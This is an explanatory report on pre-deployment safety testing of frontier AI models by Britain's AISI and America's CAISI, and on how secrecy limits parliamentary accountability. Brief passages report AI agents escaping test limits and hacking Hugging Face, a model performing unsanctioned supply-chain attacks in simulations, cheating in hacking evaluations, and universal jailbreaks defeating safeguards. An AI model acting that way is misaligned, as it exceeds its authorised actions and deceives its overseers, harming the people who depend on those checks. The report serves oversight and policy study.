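# How governments hold frontier AI developers to account when safety tests stay confidential

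## Why governments test unreleased AI models and keep the details secret

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI tools mostly did one job, such as filtering spam or playing chess. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats this breadth as what distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools. Most companies that build the leading models are American or Chinese. Since 2023, government bodies in Britain and the United States have examined some of these models before their public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. They do this by agreement with the companies, and they usually do not disclose which models they tested or what they found.

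### What the testers look for

In November 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological misuse, whether it can act on its own as an agent, how well its safeguards hold, and how it may affect society.

A dangerous ability and a weak safeguard are separate problems. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A model may be able to find holes in a bank's software but refuse to do so for a stranger. Testers want to measure the ability without refusals, and also to see how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. For this reason, developers frequently hand over models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), an announcement from the American federal standards agency.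 An outsider with only the public version cannot repeat such a test.

AISI combines several methods because no single one is sufficient. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to get a quick measure of what it can do. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, ordinary users such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and testers measure how much the AI improved their chances of success. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. It said that its tests are not government safety certificates and that it never endorses a model as safe. The tests therefore produce findings rather than a pass or fail, and the company decides whether to release the model.

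Loss of human control has become a more prominent concern. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026) and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems.

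Testing before release mainly gives people time to act on the results. A developer can repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. This may be the only chance to fix an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Early access also gives defenders a head start. A US executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order covers models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. AISI described the purpose of testing more generally, saying that it gives governments evidence on which "to decide if, when and how to intervene".

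### The two testing bodies

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. On its website, AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. (The department's name may be out of date, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which reported on AISI's work in November 2026, examines a department with the same name as the committee.) AISI is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In 2024 it wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. In its 2026 report, the committee of MPs still listed the lack of legal powers of access as a gap in Britain's arrangements, and noted that voluntary cooperation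 does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Carvao, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, and the centre is now officially CAISSI. Most documents still use CAISI.

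CAISI tests for demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It cannot compel access. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

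### Who answers to whom

"Accountability" is a loose term in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined it narrowly enough to check against a real arrangement, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, for example a minister, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Later scholarship, such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, presents much the same steps as the usual way to analyse the relationship.

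Bovens held that accountability differs from merely supplying information because it carries the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one. Other scholars thought reporting and debate were enough. The sanction can be informal, such as bad publicity, and it need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman or an audit office can usually only expose a failure and recommend a remedy; parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Bovens also distinguished transparency from accountability. Forums can use a published document, but nobody in particular has to read it, ask about it or act on it.

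Pre-deployment testing involves two accountability relationships. In the first, the developer is the actor and the testing body is the forum. The company shows its model to the testers, who question and judge the company, and it may face consequences. In the second, the testing body is the actor. In Bovens's account of parliamentary systems, voters delegate power to MPs, MPs to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs back up the same chain. AISI therefore answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament. In the US, CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary, whom Congress questions, though two former officials told the Associated Press that White House staff have recently become an informal extra step in the chain.

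Developers are only weakly accountable to testers, even without secrecy. Bovens allowed that an obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, so a voluntary test can qualify. Consequences are harder to find. AISI cannot fine a company or block a release, and NIST describes the repairs that its agreements encourage as "voluntary product improvements". If a developer ignores the findings, the testers, like Bovens's ombudsman, need someone else to apply pressure.

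The link between tester and Parliament can work well when the subject is general. The day after AISI's directors wrote to him, Burnham read the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the Commons select committees, two passages from their letter, and MPs immediately questioned him about it. The passages concerned the direction of the whole field and did not name any model. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript; Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, was one of the questioners. Burnham also had the letter published that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

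If the results for a particular model stay secret, however, Parliament cannot hold AISI or the minister to account for how they handled them. Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model, finds that a certain trick defeats its safeguards, and asks the developer for a fix. The developer explains itself, and AISI questions the explanation and checks the repair. Secrecy has not harmed these dealings, and may have helped the company's engineers to speak freely. But if an MP asks about the case and the minister refuses to say which models AISI tested, as British ministers have done, the MP cannot find out whether the developer acted on the request or ignored it, whether a fix arrived before release, why AISI passed over a rival's model, or whether it accepted a poor excuse.

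That last possibility means the damage can also affect the company's side. Only ministers, legislators or customers can press a stubborn developer to meet a request, and they cannot do so if they do not know about it.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Governments publish the results of some safety tests. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the data with the public. ABC News contrasted this with AI testing. Governments and companies give three reasons for keeping the details of AI tests secret.

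Governments keep test details secret partly to protect developers' trade secrets, usually citing commercial confidentiality. A tester with early access may learn what an unreleased model can do, roughly when it will come out and how its safeguards work, all of which competitors would like to know.

Security is another reason for secrecy. An account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would also show others how to do it, at least until the developer fixes the flaw, and the same method may work on other companies' models. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it could not publish all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". In the United States, CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and the June 2026 order classifies the government's benchmarks for hacking ability.

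Another reason for secrecy is the fear that companies will stop cooperating. Both testing bodies depend on developers to share their models voluntarily. A body that publicly embarrasses a company might not receive its next model, and no law would help it get one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and can no longer take it for granted.

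### Five facts that can travel separately

Arguments about secrecy often treat a test as a single item that a government either publishes or withholds. A test in fact produces at least five pieces of information:

1. that a test took place;
2. which model the testers examined;
3. what they found;
4. what fixes they asked the developer to make;
5. whether the developer made them.

Testing bodies already disclose some facts about their tests and withhold others. AISI's figure of 16 models and CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations reveal little beyond the fact that tests took place. CAISI disclosed much more about GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when it named the model and published an assessment. But Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, so there was no unreleased product to protect. Testing bodies can also publish their findings in more or less detail.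 A finding that a model's safeguards failed isn't of much use to an attacker unless it includes the exact wording that defeated them.

A government can also choose who learns each fact. A regulator with the power to order changes, if one exists, could receive all five. A closed committee, a group of legislators who hear evidence in private, could learn the model's name and how the developer responded to each request, and could question the minister about both without publishing either. The public could get only the number of tests, or the full findings once the developer has fixed the fault. A government might, for example, tell the public that a developer met every request but tell only a committee what the requests were.

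Officials do not always decide before testing begins who will receive the results. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies' computers. The official who announced this did not immediately explain how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

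## British ministers' refusal to tell Parliament which models were tested

MPs can put written questions to British ministers, and Parliament publishes both the questions and the answers. From October 2025, MPs used these questions to try to find out which models AISI had tested. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave them a total and later named some companies, but he would not say whether AISI had tested any of the models they asked about.

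### What MPs asked and what they learned

On 20 October 2025 an MP asked whether the government would assess how mandatory pre-deployment testing of advanced AI would affect the risk to the public. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 28 October that AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies since November 2023. He said AISI tests models both before and after release, in voluntary collaboration with developers, and that capabilities had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He gave no view on mandatory testing and did not break down the total, so MPs could not tell how many models AISI had tested before release.

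On 2 January 2026 an MP assumed that Google DeepMind had let AISI test its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. Two weeks earlier, in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), the UK government had said it was publishing AISI's first overview of its test results partly "to strengthen transparency". But in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" or on which models it could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. He did not say whether the four companies had given access, and he neither confirmed nor corrected the MP's assumption about Gemini 3.

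Two questions about Grok, xAI's chatbot, followed. The first was whether AISI had assessed it for harms before launch. In *Grok*, Narayan (2026) replied on 10 February that AISI regularly tests models from the leading companies and works with them to improve safeguards when it finds vulnerabilities, but he declined to say whether Grok was one of those models. An MP then asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok, which the department could have answered by saying it held none. On 5 March, in a second answer headed *Grok*, Narayan (2026) described AISI's general work and again declined to say whether it had tested Grok.

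Narayan's answer resembled an earlier one from the government. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Clark (2025), in *Google*, replied for the government that it expected all signatories to keep their promises and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers, but she gave no assessment of the model.

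The refusals over Grok made it harder for MPs to know which remedy to seek. This became clearer on 20 May 2026, when the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes the parliamentary record. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. MPs still did not know what had gone wrong before release, or whether AISI had been involved. If xAI never gave AISI the model, MPs might want a legal power of access. If AISI had the model but tested it only for other dangers, they could ask the minister to widen its remit. If AISI found the weakness and xAI ignored it, the obvious remedy would be a power to order fixes.

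### What ministers did disclose

Ministers were more open about the government's work with companies than about which models were tested. On 2 February 2026, between the Gemini and Grok refusals, Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, described a partnership under which Google DeepMind would give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models (written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Google DeepMind had already announced the partnership in Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025). In March, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) referred an MP to the government's published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out the terms of cooperation.

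On 28 April, in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan named the same three companies among those whose models AISI had tested. He still gave the total as "over 30", six months after he first used that figure, so MPs could hardly use it to follow AISI's work.

He went further on 20 May, telling the Commons that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", including with Anthropic on Mythos, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. If "engaged" means that AISI had access to the models, he volunteered much of what he had refused to say in January. But the word could also mean something less, such as a meeting, which MPs would need to know before being reassured by it.

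Another minister gave the Lords a much broader assurance on 22 January, eight days after the Gemini refusal. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the minister as saying that the government was ensuring that AISI "does all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any products are rolled out". This is difficult to reconcile with a voluntary system in which AISI does not certify any model as safe. A peer who tried to check the claim for a single product would have received the same refusal that Narayan had just given.

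### How well the reasons for secrecy fit these questions

Narayan cited commercial and security sensitivities. The commercial argument is strongest before a launch, when confirming a test could alert competitors to a new model. But the January question was about models that companies had already released, and Grok had been public for years, so the answers could not have revealed a launch date.

Some information remains commercially secret after a model is launched. AISI may have seen versions of the model that the company never sells, or learned how its filters work. But MPs had asked only whether AISI had been given access to a model or had tested it. The main commercial harm from answering would be embarrassment for a company that had refused access when its rivals agreed, and the company could lose customers. Such a refusal is also what Parliament would most want to know about, because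 it would show whether a voluntary scheme works.

The security argument fits even less well, because naming a tested model would not show anyone how to defeat its safeguards. Confirming that a model went untested would probably do little to help attackers find an easy target, since they can probe a public chatbot's safeguards directly. The case for silence is stronger where AISI's work overlaps with that of the intelligence agencies, because even the choice of model might reveal what worries them. Narayan said in his *Artificial Intelligence* answer of 5 March 2026 that AISI works with the national security community, but he did not give this as his reason for refusing to discuss Grok.

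Ministers did not mention the fear of losing companies' cooperation in any of their refusals, though it may be the most important reason. In a Lords exchange on national security, a minister said developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

This fear has little force once a company has announced a test itself, because a minister who confirms the test reveals nothing the company wanted to keep secret. Such announcements sometimes tell outsiders a great deal. Burges Salmon, a law firm, has described how AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with deep, non-public access and found over a dozen vulnerabilities, which led to fixes. Ministers could have answered the questions about Grok with far less detail.

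The AI Security Institute (AISI) also names models when it publishes its own results. In 2024 it published pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CyberScoop reported that the institute was still testing both companies' models in July 2026. Naming a model evidently doesn't have to end AISI's relationship with the company that made it, at least when the company has agreed to the naming.

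When ministers stay silent, however, companies have a large say in which tests the public hears about. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of developers' safety practices, found that OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, included about outside tests. Google did not name its outside testers individually. A company has more reason to publicise a test that went well, or one that found faults it quickly fixed, than to mention a request it turned down. If a developer reports no test by AISI, outsiders cannot tell whether none took place or the developer kept it quiet. If a company exaggerated AISI's findings, a minister who kept strictly to the policy could not correct it.

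AISI's publications only partly make up for this. AISI wrote in December 2025, when it introduced its trends report, that it had so far "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies" (AI Security Institute, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

### The government's best reply

The best defence of the refusals is that they protect secrets only if ministers always give them. Suppose Narayan had answered the January question by confirming access for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and declining to comment on xAI. People would have concluded that xAI had refused access. To protect one company's secret, he would have to decline to comment on all four, even where the truth was harmless or already public. Intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny reports about their work for the same reason. On this view, it does not matter that Google had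 nothing to lose from a direct answer about Gemini 3.

Ministers can also argue that offering developers confidentiality in return for access has worked. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that AISI was "unparalleled globally" in its access to models before release. He had seen no reason to think that changing its institutional design would improve that access, but said he would keep the matter under review. These remarks are from *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript that members and witnesses had not had the chance to correct. In April he told MPs that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". If publicity led even one major developer to withdraw, AISI might miss a dangerous flaw, and that harm would outweigh the benefit of answering an MP's question.

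Access has real benefits, but the government has been too inconsistent to rely on the argument that a uniform refusal prevents guesswork. Narayan confirmed AISI's involvement with Mythos two months after refusing to discuss Grok. His April list named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not xAI or Meta. He introduced the list with "including", so the omissions prove nothing, but they still encourage guesswork.

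A fixed rule would be more consistent. AISI could, for example, name every model it had tested once six months had passed since the model's release, whatever the result. Nobody could infer anything from a minister's silence before then. The list would still expose any company that had not taken part, and the disagreement is about whether that is acceptable. If companies would keep taking part because they value AISI's expertise or fear regulation, the government is withholding the names for little benefit. If they would withdraw, ministers are right to worry, but Parliament then has a reason to ask whether AISI should depend on companies' consent.

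### Freedom of information requests

An MP has no right of appeal against an unhelpful written answer. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 offers a slower route that is open to anyone. A public authority must say whether it holds the requested information, and must supply it unless an exemption applies. Someone who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. Requests about the AI Security Institute go to its parent department, which is now the Cabinet Office. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the government had disbanded the institute's previous parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

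Several exemptions could apply to a model test. Some carry a public-interest test, so the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater.

| Exemption | What it covers | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| National security (section 24) | Information that the authority needs to withhold to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |
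| Confidence (section 41) | Information obtained from someone else, who could sue for breach of confidence over its release | Not under the Act, though the law of confidence has a public-interest defence |
| Security bodies (section 23) | Information that comes from, or relates to, bodies such as MI5 and GCHQ | No |

The confidence exemption would probably protect technical documents that a developer gave AISI. It is less clear whether it covers results AISI produced itself, or the bare fact of a test, because the exemption applies only to information obtained from someone else. The commercial exemption should weaken as a model ages, so a request for the names of models that had been on sale for a year would stand a better chance than one for last month's findings. But an authority can also refuse to say whether it holds any information, if saying so would cause the harm the exemption is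 meant to prevent. A department could use this to give the same non-answer about Grok that Narayan gave in Parliament.

The Information Commissioner does not appear to have ruled on a request for AISI's model tests. DSIT's *Response* (2024) shows that one request about AISI led to a partial release, but that request concerned the guest list criteria and costs of a San Francisco conference.

Decisions about AISI's former parent department suggest that a requester would struggle to get this information. When one person asked about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment, the department released some of the information and withheld the rest, citing commercial interests and the effective conduct of public affairs. The Commissioner upheld both grounds, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025).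 In a case about the 2024 general election, a complaint got the requester most of a report that the department had first withheld entirely on national security grounds. The department released it with redactions while the Commissioner was investigating. The Commissioner accepted the redactions, and the requester has appealed, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

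A tribunal ruling against the tax authority, HMRC, is more encouraging. In 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a tax relief specialist, asked whether HMRC's compliance staff used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. HMRC said it held relevant information but would not release it. It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any, and the Information Commissioner accepted this. The tribunal disagreed, according to *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), a report from SCL, a technology law society. It held that HMRC could not take back its confirmation and had produced no evidence that confirming its use of AI would help fraudsters. Even if the exemption had applied, the tribunal would have put more weight on accountability for the government's use of AI.

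By the same reasoning, a department that refused to confirm a test of Grok might have to show how confirmation would hurt xAI or national security. But the parallel is limited, because Elsbury's case concerned the government's own use of AI and an exemption for tax collection. Tribunals at this level also do not bind one another, and judges tend to give ministers more leeway on national security.

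### Committees and the Onwurah letter

Select committees can press harder than individual MPs because they can call witnesses and return to a subject for months, but they still depend on people turning up. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and work. AISI did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members were unavailable. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

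Three days earlier Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had written to Narayan. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework, whether the rules for reporting such events were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models properly before release. Narayan could have answered this last question without naming a model, so his usual reason for refusing did not apply.

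The rest of the letter was about Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a public body that funds research, and had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. Clifford soon resigned from ARIA (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, letter of 7 September 2026).

Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said that she would publish it. It is unclear whether Narayan met the deadline. His statement to the Commons on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), described the summer's incidents, including one at AISI, but was not a reply to her. In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who had asked separately about AI regulation, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".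 That left open the question of new legal requirements, which Onwurah had also raised.

MPs questioned AISI in public on 13 October, in a session with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. They asked the companies how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such a hearing offers a way around the ministers' refusal, because a company can say whether it gave AISI a model even if the government won't confirm it. xAI, whose chatbot had prompted two of the refusals, was not on the companies' panel.

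## The AI Security Institute's unnamed results and private requests for fixes

Ministers have refused to tell MPs which models AISI has tested, but AISI has published many of its findings. It published the first findings on 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. They covered five large language models from "major labs", which AISI (2024) called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them.

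### Five models and five colours

AISI ran the tests in April 2024 on models the public could already use, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The tests covered the models' hacking skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, ability to act as agents, and safeguards.

Models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved simple hacking exercises meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two could finish short agent tasks, such as simple software engineering problems, but could not plan and carry out longer ones. Every model whose safeguards AISI tested was "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its developer's rules. Some gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to jailbreak them.

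Withholding models' names matters little when a finding applies to every model. A business choosing a chatbot in 2024 could learn from AISI that all the models it tested were easy to trick. But it would have been more useful to know which ones gave harmful answers without any trickery, and AISI didn't disclose that. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders also didn't know whether AISI had tested the companies' latest versions.

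Three days before the results came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that AISI could test a model only if the company agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It also argued that developers can game benchmarks, for example by training a model on the test questions. AISI kept its 600 questions private, which makes that kind of cheating harder. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but not the models' names.

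### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first analysis of trends across two years of testing. The report aggregates most of AISI's results from more than 30 systems, and AISI wrote that it did not intend to compare specific models or developers. The lines in the charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, so readers can see how fast the top scores rose but not which models achieved them.

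AISI grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the top models averaged 50%. Earlier that year, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, the kind that usually takes a person more than ten years to learn. AISI also measured the length of the tasks that models could complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. That length was doubling roughly every eight months, and rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

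Models still had difficulty with attacks that had many stages. In one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that imitate a target, models rarely got through the second or third of nine stages, even when they attempted each stage separately. This result was soon out of date. In December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

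AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. But some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, which it called Model A and Model B. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat Model A's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat Model B's, about 40 times as long.

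The 10-minute attack on Model A used a publicly known weakness, so the model's developer had either missed it or left it in place. Readers cannot tell which company developed the model or whether it later fixed the weakness.

Progress was also uneven. Among very recent releases, some systems could be broken with simple, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours. AISI attributed this mainly to how much effort and money each company had put into its defences, and to which systems it chose to protect best. This may be the publication's most important finding for anyone who wants to hold a developer to account, but it is of little use to them because AISI left out the names.

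### When AISI names a model

AISI has named models far more often since then. It has not stated a policy on naming on its blog, but its posts up to October 2026 follow a rough pattern.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) names open-weight models freely. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI also published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models. AISI does not need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and it has no early access to lose if the developer dislikes the result.

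AISI also names closed models that their developers have made public. In spring 2026 it published separate assessments of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It can also name a model it received early, as it did in a November 2025 post on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Companies presumably agree to be named, since AISI depends on them for access, though the blog's summaries do not mention consent.

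AISI also names models when its findings are unfavourable. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. It named Anthropic's Mythos 5 when explaining an incident in its own testing that summer, which it had disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026). Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified several ways to jailbreak the model. At the time of that article, AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models but had evaluated 22 models anonymously.

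The AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly leaves out company names when it describes weaknesses across several companies at once. The Trends Report is the main example. In July 2026, without naming any company, AISI summarised its work on the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI, and separately reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

One possible explanation is that a company can accept a frank assessment of its own model, especially one that calls the model unusually capable, but a ranking of safeguards would embarrass the company that came last, and AISI needs access to that company's next model. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the published record better than commercial or security reasons do. If AISI can say publicly that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves in simulations, it could probably name the company behind Model A without helping an attacker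 much, at least once the company had fixed or retired the model.

### How a request for a fix works

AISI also uses its findings to get weaknesses repaired. A remediation request is a testing body's or regulator's request that a developer fix a weakness it has found. AISI's requests have no legal force. In outline, a full request has four steps:

1. **Test.** AISI's specialists pose as attackers and try to get answers that the company's own policies forbid.
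2. **Private report.** AISI tells the developer what it found, so that the company's engineers can reproduce the problem.
3. **Change.** The developer decides what to do. It can retrain the model to refuse, add a second system that watches conversations and blocks harmful answers, or do nothing.
4. **Retest.** AISI tries again, if it still has access, to find out whether the weakness has gone and whether a slightly different attack still works.

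The retest is easy to overlook. A developer can block the exact attack in AISI's report and honestly call the request complete, even if a close variant still succeeds. The retest is also the step most likely to be delayed or skipped if AISI gets the model shortly before its release.

The companies themselves have described some of these repairs. In September 2025, AISI welcomed accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of their voluntary work with the institute in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The clearest public result is still the fixes made to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent after AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

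Those fixes are decent evidence that the process can work, but weaker evidence of how often it works, because companies choose which cases to make public and it is unclear how many of the dozen or so weaknesses remained at launch. Narayan, the AI minister, made a broader claim when the Trends Report came out, but did not give a number. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes him as saying that the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

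### What the science department counted

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time, presented its 2025–26 annual report to the Commons in July 2026. The report repeated the totals of more than 30 models and over 100 technical staff, and added that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026). It put continued investment in AISI at £240 million as part of a four-year research budget, or £60 million a year if spread evenly.

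All of these figures describe AISI's size and activity. The department's account of AISI's performance does not include how many weaknesses AISI found, how many fixes it requested or how many the companies made. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" through testing before release, and link to the annual report, but the report's pages on AISI's performance contain no such count. Even if "dozens" is right, it does not show how many of those vulnerabilities the companies fixed.

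DSIT did publish figures of this kind about itself. It received 12,100 letters and emails from the public and answered 89% of them within 20 working days. Its internal auditors agreed 73 actions with the department to deal with risks they had found. The figure of 73 reveals nothing sensitive, but an MP could use it to ask a year later how many of the actions the department had completed. AISI's work came under the heading "technology you can trust". The department's only indicator for that heading was the share of adults who had come across potentially harmful content online, which does not depend on how well AISI does its job.

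### Who can check a fix

The developer knows what it changed, but it has an interest in saying the weakness is fixed. AISI is the outsider best placed to check the fix because it knows the original weakness and can repeat the test. However, its independence is limited because it relies on the company for access to the next model, so it may be tempted to accept a partial fix. Nobody outside the government routinely reviews its judgement.

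Independent researchers can attack the public version of a model, and sometimes they will find a weakness that AISI reported. They cannot confirm a particular fix, because they do not know what AISI reported. If their attacks fail, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the researchers may have missed it. CAISI could check some fixes when it tests a model jointly with AISI, as it did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But CAISI also depends on voluntary access, which a developer could withhold to avoid a second check.

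A minister can ask AISI for its records, but Parliament then has to rely on the minister's account of them. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments on Parliament's behalf, might be a better choice. It has a legal right to see departments' papers, and could take a sample of AISI's requests for fixes, check whether AISI retested after each one, and publish its conclusions without the technical details. Because it would check AISI's paperwork rather than the models, it would catch a missing retest more easily than a poor one.

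### An invented example: the missing nine fixes

If the government agreed to publish how many requests developers had completed, it would probably want to give one total for all companies, since that seems safest. The figures below are invented to show what a total can hide.

In one year AISI sends ten requests to each of four companies, 40 in all. The companies complete 30 of them, and AISI announces a completion rate of 75%. At least two very different years would produce that figure:

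| Company's code | Fixes completed in an even year | Fixes completed in an uneven year |
|---|---|---|
| W | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| X | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Y | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Z | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **All four** | **30 of 40 (75%)** | **30 of 40 (75%)** |

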